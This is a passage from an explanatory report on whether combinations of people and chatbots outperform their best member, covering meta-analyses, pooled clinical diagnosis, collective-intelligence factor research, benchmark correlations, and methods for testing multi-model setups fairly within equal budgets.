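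Performance also depended on the type of task. Combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when people chose among fixed options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance because it came from only 34 comparisons. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

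Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. A later analysis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded.

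Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results against both baselines. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. AI agents carried out most of the analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample at each stage.

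### Physicians and models in one pool

People can also answer independently and let software combine the answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five models from different companies, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

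Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If a physician ranks pulmonary embolism second and two models rank it first and third, that diagnosis scores 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 = 1.83. The software also weighted each list by its source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

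Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results. Physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to name the same wrong disease than a physician and a model were. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

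Pooling the five models without physicians helped less. The pool included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model did, but ranked it first only about as often as the best model did.

The physicians diagnosed the cases without seeing the models' answers, so a confident but wrong reply could not lead them to drop a correct diagnosis. This independence probably helped the pooled result, and it is lost when a physician reads a chatbot's answer before deciding. The platform also chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

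### When AI advisers disagree

A second opinion can make people more careful, but it can also lead them to reject a right answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's recommendation. Some also received a second opinion on every review. Those who did followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so trusting it less in general could hurt accuracy on three times as many reviews as it could help. Accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment, which had 428 people. In the next, which had 516, it fell in two of the four second-opinion groups.

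Whether the second opinion was labelled as another person's or another AI's made little difference. All the second opinions came from crowd workers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label and not the effect of advice from a second model. In a third experiment, people received a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked at least once became less likely to follow wrong advice and did not reject more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

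In the part of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) that varied the number of AI advisers, 260 people each made 50 yes/no predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered once, received advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each adviser was a decision tree (a simple predictive program) that was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations.

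People were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not measurably more accurate in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Even with three advisers, people in the dating task typically scored below the 70% they would have reached by copying a single adviser every time.

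Agreement among the three advisers had a strong effect, as the cases in which a person's first answer conflicted with the majority show.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right answer, advisers unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the right answer, advisers split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept the right answer, advisers unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept the right answer, advisers split | 60% | 75% | 65% |

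Unanimous advice helped people whose first answer was wrong and harmed people whose first answer was right. A single dissenting adviser had the opposite effect. When five advisers split three to two, people's second answers were no more accurate than their first.

If three independent advisers each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, they are right in 93% of the cases where all three agree. Commercial models make many of the same errors, so the tenant should be less confident in three matching replies than that figure suggests.

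People may also overlook useful disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated one AI's advice into parts based on different kinds of data, such as images. People followed the advice more when they could see that the parts agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions, even though conflicts gave information about when the AI was wrong. People may have ignored the conflicts because the interface didn't explain what they meant. Council, which shows where two reports differ, could have the same problem.

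Very few experiments let people use several commercial chatbots freely. The closest ones use advisers the researchers set up. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants choose among three AI advisers built to match their values to different degrees. They pick one to consult, to draft a message or to act for them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a forecasting game in which people may receive advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. Awan and colleagues point out that earlier user studies mostly covered one chatbot at a time, and their own survey asked about satisfaction rather than performance. None of these studies measured whether a person gets a better answer with three chatbots than with one.

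## Whether one score can describe a group across many tasks

A combination of chatbots that diagnoses written medical cases well may still write poor market reports. In that case, each kind of work needs its own test. But if combinations that do well on one task usually do well on others, a single score could replace many tests.

Psychologists asked this question about individuals long before anyone asked it about groups. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that people who score above average on one kind of mental test usually score above average on other kinds too. He explained this with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together. IQ tests mainly measure this factor.

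### Extracting a general factor

Suppose 40 groups each do the same five tasks. The simplest way to look for a general factor has four steps:

1. Rescale the scores on each task so that their variance, a measure of how much the groups differ, is 1. The five tasks then have a total variance of 5.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tasks across the 40 groups.
3. Find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from group to group, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first component.
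4. Divide its variance by 5 to get its share of the total.

If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.28, all five tasks get the same weight, 1/√5. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.28 = 10.6, and the weights divide this by 5, which leaves 2.12. The share is therefore

(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 42%.

For k tasks that all correlate at r, it is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.28 | Correlation 0.73 |
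|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks | 33% | 52% | 82% |
| 5 tasks | 20% | 42% | 78% |
| 10 tasks | 10% | 35% | 76% |

So 42% is less impressive than it sounds, because five tasks with nothing in common would give 20%, and chance would raise that figure in a small sample. The share also falls as more tasks are added, even if the correlations stay the same.

The first component also includes some variance specific to each task. Stricter methods of factor analysis are designed to keep only the variance the tasks share. In the example, a common factor would account for 28% of the total variance.

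A large share shows that groups keep roughly the same order from task to task, but it doesn't explain why. Suppose each task draws on many small, independent skills, and any two tasks have 28% of those skills in common. The correlations would again be 0.28 and the first component would again account for 42% of the variance, even though no single ability underlies all five tasks. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman's theory in 1916.

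### Groups of people

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied Spearman's method to 699 people working in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. The correlations between the five tasks in the main analysis averaged 0.28, and the first component accounted for 43% of the variance, almost exactly what the formula gives. The second component accounted for 18%. With a stricter method, the first factor accounted for only 31%.

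Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence and gave each group a score on it. The score accounts for groups' results much better on some tasks than on others. The square of its correlation with results on a task is the share of the differences between groups' results that it accounts for.

| Task | Correlation with the group score | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
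| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgments | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The average of the last column is 43%, which is the first component's share of the variance. Someone who wanted a group for brainstorming would learn little from the group's overall score.

Predicting performance on a task that wasn't used to calculate the score is a harder test. Each group also played checkers against a computer, and the group's score had a correlation of 0.52 with the result. With only 40 groups, the true correlation could be from about 0.25 to 0.7. In the second study, with 152 groups, the first component explained 44% of the variance, but the score's correlation with a final task, designing a building, was only 0.28.

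Across both studies, a group's score correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation, or did better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The correlation with this test of social perceptiveness was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

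That test may be a poor measure of how people differ. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that most people without a condition such as autism often score near its maximum. *High-performing teams*, a later study of 85 students, found no significant link between group performance and social perceptiveness, turn-taking or the share of women. This weakens the parallel with Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people who consider the AI's point of view do better with it.

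### The dispute over the collective factor

In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed six samples from four studies and concluded that a general factor does not explain much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed the whole literature in *g versus c* (2021) and found some support for this conclusion. They calculated, using a stricter method, that the factor accounted for an average of 30% of the variance in eight sets of results. Some statisticians want at least 50%. But Rowe and colleagues point out that an ordinary IQ test given to 85 people also reached only 30%, so individual intelligence would fail that standard too.

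The first component's share of the variance can also mislead when there are few tasks. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested 86 groups that worked together online. According to Rowe and colleagues, the first component explained 42% of the variance, close to the original result. But the battery had only three tasks, so the share could not have been lower than 33%, and half of the correlations in the study were not positive. Barlow and Dennis concluded that there was no collective factor.

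Working online cannot fully explain Barlow and Dennis's result. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a study by members of the original team, reports that the first component explained 49% of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. With eight tasks, as in this study, the minimum is 12.5%, so both figures are much stronger evidence of a common factor than Barlow and Dennis's 42%.

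Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a group's scores on different tasks rise and fall together, but disputed the cause. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. The correlation of 0.15 in the original studies would account for about 2%. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this gap. Bates and Gupta used several tasks from IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, and a group is likely to do well on these if one member can solve them.

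Rowe and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of score predict performance on later group tasks. The collective score had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40, while the members' average IQ had one of only 0.06. However, earlier reviews of group performance in general had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' IQ. The collective score therefore predicted performance better than IQ in a few samples where IQ was an unusually poor predictor, but its correlation was no higher than the one usually found for IQ.

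The most serious problem is that all the attempts by Woolley and her coauthors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. Her team also supplied all but one of the samples behind the figure of 0.26.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) replied in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* with a much larger analysis, covering 22 studies, 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a review for the OECD, Woolley puts the group's way of working at more than twice the importance of individual skill. This way of working includes how much effort members make, how they plan the work, and whether they each do what they are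 good at.

The larger analysis is a better response to Bates and Gupta than to the worry about independence. It found that some tasks depend more on individual skill than others, and Woolley suggests that studies that found a large effect of IQ used too many tasks of this kind. But Woolley and another author of the 2010 paper also worked on the analysis. The measures of how groups worked came from the same kind of sessions as the groups' scores, so a session that went well for some other reason could have raised both.

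Woolley also concedes that the number of factors depends partly on the test, and can change with the mix of tasks or with whether one member or several can enter answers at once. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analyzed a dataset of the same size and found the best fit with three narrower factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) beneath the general one. A single score may therefore summarize a group fairly but leave out differences that matter for a particular job.

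### The general factor in language models

The ranking of language models changes less from task to task than the ranking of groups of people does. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If every pair of ten benchmarks correlated at that level, the first principal component would explain about 76% of the variance. This consistency is also why a scale that gives each model a single ability score can fit most benchmark scores.

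Part of this consistency may come from comparing old models with new ones, and the effect can be large. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and half are new. Within each half, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, but the new models average three standard deviations higher on both. Across the whole sample, the correlation is then

(3/2)² / (1 + (3/2)²) = 0.69.

That is almost as high as Epoch AI's figure, although once a model's age is known, its result on one benchmark doesn't help predict its result on the other. Children aged six to sixteen would also show a strong general factor because of their differences in age, which is why IQ tests compare children with others of their own age. Larger size and more training data can have the same effect as a later release date if they raise scores on everything. A group of models trained on much the same data also contains fewer independent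 cases than it has models.

Even so, a model's overall score helps predict how the model will do on a new benchmark, whatever caused the score. The score is less useful for choosing among models of similar age and size.

A panel of strong chatbots will probably beat a panel of weak ones at most tasks, even if the method of combining their work adds nothing. A general factor would then appear among the panels, but it would reflect only the quality of their members. Bates and Gupta made essentially this argument about groups of people.

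### Average scores for groups of machines

Computer scientists have also tried to define a machine's intelligence without looking for a factor at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for a single agent, which Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis, took as a starting point for groups. The agent acts in many test environments and receives rewards, and its intelligence is

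Σ 2^(−K) × (expected total reward),

where the sum runs over all environments and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. An environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Simple environments therefore dominate the result, a weakness that Halmes discusses. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, either.

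Halmes replaced rewards with accuracy on yes/no problems. In the simulated groups, an agent with ability α solves a problem of difficulty λ with probability

P = 1/2 + 1 / (1 + exp(2λ/α)).

An agent's chance of answering correctly is 100% for a problem of no difficulty and falls towards 50%, a coin toss, as problems get harder. The agents working on a problem vote on the answer, and the group's score is a weighted average of its accuracy over all the problems. Halmes also let the agents divide the work using a rule borrowed from ant colonies, in which a problem attracts more agents when the group is doing badly on it.

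The weights affect how much a group seems to gain. Suppose three independent agents each have an ability of 2. On a problem of difficulty 1, each agent is right 77% of the time and a majority vote is right 86% of the time. On a problem of difficulty 4, the figures are 52% and 53%. Voting adds about 9 points to the score if the easier problem has nine tenths of the weight, and about 2 if the harder one does.

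A tester can calculate such an average for any group, even if the group's results on different tasks are unrelated. The average is a summary the tester chose, whereas a general factor is a claim about how results on different tasks vary together across many groups.

### The Superminds Test

In *Superminds Test* (April 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tried to measure the collective intelligence of MoltBook, a social network on which more than two million AI agents post and comment. They define a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member would alone, without anyone having assigned roles or rules.

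The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, which posted tasks and left the others to respond. The tasks had three levels, each meant to test something that the level above it requires.

| | Joint reasoning | Combining information | Basic interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions from Humanity's Last Exam | School math with the facts spread over several comments | Continuing a count |
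| Posts | 2,158 | 103 | 50 |
| Posts without a reply from other agents | 98.4% | 90.3% | 70% |

On the exam questions, at least one comment contained the right answer in 0.19% of cases, and the discussion as a whole reached it in 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues chose these two because they were the most capable of the models that commonly ran the agents.

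Nearly all of this gap comes from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions reached the right answer three times, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude. These numbers are too small to show much about how well the agents reason together. But most of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning.

Li and colleagues also removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest of these discussions to nine models to see whether it helped. Three models did better, five did worse and one stayed the same. The largest gain was three questions and the largest loss was four.

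The agents that did reply could often combine information. Eleven of 12 attempts at the math problems were right. Counting was supposed to be the easiest level, but only 6 of 17 comments continued the sequence correctly. Agents may have had little reason to continue a stranger's count. The three levels therefore seem to rank the tasks by how often agents respond, but not by how well they respond.

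Li and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents does not become collectively intelligent just by growing, and that the main obstacle is how little the agents interact. The evidence supports this for MoltBook, but it is less relevant to a product such as Fusion, whose software makes every member of the panel answer and passes the answers on.

### Why one combination has no factor of its own

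MoltBook's results are a profile, a set of scores for one group on several tasks. No analysis could extract a general factor from them, because that requires correlations between tasks, which can only be calculated from several groups that did the same tasks. Two groups would be too few, because the correlation between any two tasks would be exactly 1 or −1 unless the groups tied on one of them.

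The tenant with three chatbots is in the same position. If their combination scores 80% on legal questions, 60% on math and 40% on recipes, the scores may be useful, but they can't show whether good legal answers go with good math answers. Repeating the tests would produce more scores, but these would vary only by chance or because the tenant used the chatbots differently.

The tenant could form more groups from the same chatbots, since five chatbots give 26 different groups of two or more. But each chatbot would belong to 15 of those groups. If one chatbot is much better than the rest, the groups that include it may do better on every task, and the resulting factor would mostly measure whether a group includes that chatbot.

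One person can get an IQ score because thousands of others have already taken the same test. A single combination of people and chatbots could get a comparable score if researchers had tested many other combinations on the same tasks and found a general factor in the results. The score would place that combination on a scale with the others. No such scale exists yet for people working with several chatbots.

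### The study that would be needed

Researchers would have to test many combinations on many tasks. They should vary the models and the method of combining their work separately, to distinguish the effect of strong members from that of a good method. For example, two sets of three models could each vote, review one another's drafts and merge their reports in separate tests. Some combinations should include people, assigned at random. Using models of similar age and size would keep differences between generations from creating a factor in the scores.

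A study needs to test many combinations of chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the average in the human studies, it needs about 114 independent groups. Rowe and colleagues estimate that about four fifths of the human studies were too small to detect their main effects reliably.

The tasks should require different kinds of cooperation as well as different knowledge. Woolley's review describes tests in which human groups generate ideas, choose an answer, settle conflicting aims or carry out a plan. It also distinguishes work that members do separately and then combine from work that they pass along in sequence or develop together. Chatbots can work in all these ways, by voting, checking a draft in turn or revising a plan over several rounds. A test with only multiple-choice questions would cover little of this range.

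The decisive step is to predict results on tasks that weren't used to calculate the score. With 20 tasks, researchers could calculate each combination's score from 15 and use it to predict its results on the other five. They should choose those five in advance and include some that are unlike the first 15. To keep the test fair, they could estimate the weights from half of the combinations and make predictions for the other half, with no model appearing in both halves.

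They would also have to compare the group score with a simpler predictor, the best single member's score on the same 15 tasks. Suppose each predictor correlates at 0.6 with the results on the remaining tasks, so that either one alone accounts for 36% of the variation. If the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.9, using both accounts for only 38%, and testing the best member would have been almost enough. If they correlate at 0.3, using both accounts for 55%, and the group score would add a good deal of information to the best member's score.

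## How to test a combination fairly

People who use several chatbots need to know whether the combination does a particular job better than a simpler arrangement would for the same time and money. They rarely need a score that covers every kind of task. Suppose a tenants' advice charity wants to know whether its advisers should put each question to three chatbots instead of one. It should settle the details of the test in advance, because choices made after seeing the results tend to favour the option the tester hoped would win.

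### Fixing the system and the tasks

The charity starts by writing down exactly what it is testing:

- the version of each model, with its instructions and its tools, such as web search
- the advisers who will take part
- the joining rule, for example that the adviser picks one reply or that a model merges all three
- the limits on time and money for each question

Product names don't identify the tested models precisely enough. While building a shared system for testing agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). Resellers may also supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

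The joining rule should cover what happens when a model fails to answer. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes software for panels of models that can either stop when one fails or continue without it. If it continues, some of the "three-model" answers come from two models, so the charity should record which models answered each question, which failed and how much text they processed.

The best test questions are ones tenants have asked, with personal details removed. A public benchmark can mislead even if it covers the right subject. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NovelQA, which puts all its questions about a novel to a model at once. Readers would normally ask one at a time, which makes it expensive to use a model that rereads the whole novel for each question. A method that looks up only the relevant passages was about as accurate. It cost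 half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions were asked one at a time.

Private data can also change which model looks best. Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues used small, older models to find duplicated code in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025). The model that did best on a company's private code had produced mixed results on public datasets. On the private code, 39.7% of the duplicates it reported were real, and combining two models raised the best result to 46.9%. On smaller public datasets, pairs of models often did worse than single ones.

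The charity also needs a marking scheme before the test. A typical web benchmark gives the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Wrong legal advice can likewise do more harm than "I don't know", so it should lose more marks. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which system wrote them.

Finally, the charity randomly divides the questions into a practice set and a test set. It uses the practice set to choose models and refine instructions, and uses the test set only once.

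### What to compare it with

Each model answers all the questions alone, with the same tools and instructions it has in the combination. The model that does best on the practice set becomes the main point of comparison on the test set. Testers can answer different questions by comparing the combination with each of four baselines.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Best member, one answer | The combination is better than its best part, perhaps only because it spends more |
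| Best member with the whole budget | Extra spending alone doesn't explain the gain |
| Adviser alone | The chatbots help |
| Adviser with the best chatbot, same time limit | The additional chatbots help |

Suppose the three chatbots cost 5, 3 and 2 cents per question and merging their replies costs another 5, so each question costs 15 cents in total. If the 5-cent chatbot is the best of the three, the same money buys two of its answers and a merger, or three of its answers to vote on. This comparison can change the conclusion, because merging two runs of the same model produced most of the gain in OpenRouter's test of Fusion.

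The case for such baselines goes back to the 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues. They reran three published programming agents on the 164 problems of HumanEval and compared them with much simpler methods. The agents debugged their code, explored alternatives or reflected on their mistakes. One simple method called the same model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. Another did the same but made the model's choices more random each time.

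The second simple method did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. A cascade, which moves to a stronger model after each failure, also did well, so some combinations passed this test. Retrying works on programming problems because a failed test shows when to try again. The charity has no such signal for legal answers, so it would have to let the best member vote on or merge its own attempts.

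Spending more on one model doesn't always help, either. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The charity should therefore use the practice set to try several ways of spending the budget on its best chatbot, such as longer reasoning, more searches or repeated answers, and use the most successful one in the final test.

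A fair test should report costs along with accuracy. On one of the web benchmarks, one pairing of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Prices change quickly, so a record of how much text the models processed lets others recalculate the cost later. Chen included two further baselines, the cheapest model and a random choice among models at the same cost, which an expensive combination should beat easily.

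In comparisons that involve people, each adviser should answer a question only once, because they would remember it the second time. The charity should assign questions and conditions at random, with different advisers answering the same question alone, with one chatbot and with three chatbots. The time limit should be the same in every condition, so that the results reflect how reading three replies leaves less time to look up the law.

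A test that leaves people out can underestimate what a combination can do. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

### One agent or several for the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most careful equal-budget comparisons between a single agent and a group that divides up a task. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks of multi-step work. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group. In one, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated, or did both. All the agents had the same tools, and a group could take no more steps in total than a single agent.

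The table shows the average success rates, with the best and worst kind of group for each benchmark.

| | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |

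The average change in performance from using several agents was −0.3% across all groups and benchmarks, but that average combines very large gains and losses. The column for the best kind of group also slightly overstates how well groups perform, because the best of the four kinds was chosen after the results were known.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extreme results to whether the work could be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks often took only a few steps, each dependent on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although it needed only the agent doing the crafting.

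They also conclude that more agents stop helping once one agent alone succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table supports this only loosely. The large gain occurred below that level, but so did the mixed results on command-line tasks, and debate improved results on the office tasks, where one agent alone already succeeded 63% of the time. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether more agents will help.

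It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total amount of text, but their overhead figures imply that groups processed 1.6 to 6.2 times as much as a single agent. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so the results cover the effect of dividing work but not the benefit of mixing different models.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, instead equalized the amount of reasoning, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). On questions that require connecting several facts, one agent did as well as a group or better.

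Their explanation uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let X be everything one agent has read, M the message it passes on, and Y the right answer. If M depends only on X, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A second agent that sees only the message therefore can't learn more about the answer from it than it could have learned from the original material.

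The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of what it has read. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when one agent loses track of a long text, or when the group uses more computation. The inequality also doesn't rule out a benefit from adding a different model, which may have learned something in training that isn't in the material.

*PACE* (2026) compares debate with a single agent at several reasoning budgets. Debate led by 7.7 percentage points at 100 tokens, but neither the group nor the single agent could finish reasoning within that limit. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. A tester should also measure how much reasoning the models actually used, because Tran and Kiela found faults in how some companies' interfaces enforce such limits, particularly for Gemini 2.5, and these faults can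 make groups look better than they are.

In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic problems whose structure they could control. Some were long chains in which each step needed the previous result, and others had parts that could be solved separately. A trained coordinator divided each problem among copies of one model, and the researchers compared the result with the same model working alone.

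With a weak model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the group did better than the single agent on every structure except long chains. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, most of this advantage disappeared, except on problems with false notes planted in the text. The single agent got almost none of those right, and the group did much better.

That exception is weaker evidence about groups than it first appears. The coordinator had trained on problems with planted notes. When Ke and colleagues left those problems out of the training, the group did about as badly as the single agent, which had received no extra training. A fair baseline would have been a single agent trained on the same problems.

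Their result on 200 difficult web research questions has a similar gap. The group scored 11.0% and a single research agent scored 8.6%, but the group typically ran the research agent three or four times per question. The comparison should also include a single research agent that makes the same number of attempts and merges the results.

### Choosing members without fooling oneself

A tester who tries many combinations and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. For example, in the bioengineering study by Ye and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 90.0% on the 359 multiple-choice questions, and a vote among the five most accurate models scored 91.1%, a gain of four questions. The researchers then scored every possible group of five and found one that reached 92.5%, nine questions more than Gemini alone.

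The 21 models in the study can form 20,349 different groups of five. Suppose a group is no better than Gemini, and on 6% of questions one of the two is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.3 points. A lead of 2.5 points would be unusual for a single group chosen in advance but unsurprising for the best of 20,349, even though the groups overlap and their results are not independent.

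The winning group included Qwen 3.5 0.8B, one of the smallest models in the study. Its votes may complement those of the stronger models, or they may just happen to suit these questions. Ye and colleagues call 92.5% an upper limit on what their search could gain, and recommend using some questions to choose the group and others to test it.

The charity can do this with its practice and test sets. If it has too few questions to divide once, it can split them into five parts, choose a group of chatbots using four parts, and test that group on the fifth. Repeating this until each part has been used for testing shows how well the method of choosing works, although the chosen group may differ each time.

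### How many questions

When two systems answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. Let W be the share of questions that the combination wins in this way and L the share that it loses. The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (W + L) / (W − L)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good systems would appear to differ only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

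If the combination wins on 6% of questions and loses on 4%, it is two points better, and

n = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960.

Testing both systems on the same questions saves a good deal of work. If each system answered its own random sample, the test would need about 6,000 questions per system to detect a difference between 80% and 82% accuracy. Larger differences need far fewer questions. If the combination beats the other system on 10% of the shared questions and loses on 2%, the test needs about 150.

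A charity with 200 suitable questions can't reliably detect a two-point gain. If the systems differ on 10% of questions, the gain would have to be about 6 points to be detected reliably. The charity can still report the difference with a margin of error, which is more useful than saying only that the combination won or lost.

The same reasoning applies to reports with graded scores, except that the variance of the difference between two systems' scores on a task replaces W + L. In Microsoft's test of Critique, the standard error of 1.9 points on 100 tasks implies a standard deviation of 19 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point gain would take about 700 tasks.

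Repeating the same questions shows how much the results vary by chance, but it doesn't replace asking new ones. When Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs. The number of people also matters, because two thousand answers from two advisers would show a lot about those two but little about the others.

### Dividing the credit among members

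If the combination passes the test, the charity may want to know which models produced the gain. In the earlier table of ten questions, model A got seven right, models B and C got six each, and the oracle score was nine. If the oracle score is used to measure the group's value, all three models are equally valuable, because each got one question right that the other two got wrong, and removing any one of them lowers the score by one.

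The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives a different answer. Each member's value is the number of extra questions the group gets right when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 1 |
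| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 3.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The averages add up to nine, the group's whole value, while the losses from removing each model add up to three. The difference comes from the six questions that more than one model got right. Removing one model doesn't lose any of these questions, so the removal method gives no model credit for them. The Shapley value divides the credit for each one equally among the models that got it right.

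Which figure to use depends on the decision. A charity thinking of cancelling one subscription should look at the loss from removing that model. The Shapley value suits dividing a payment among several suppliers, but a supplier could exploit it by entering the same model twice. Two identical copies of A would get 2.17 each, for a total of 4.33 instead of 3.33, without answering any more questions correctly.

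Both calculations also assume that the group always picks the right answer when one of its models gives it. If the joining rule is a majority vote, adding B and C to A lowers the score by one. To measure what each model contributes in practice, the charity would have to run the smaller groups with its actual joining rule.

### Updates and responsibility for testing

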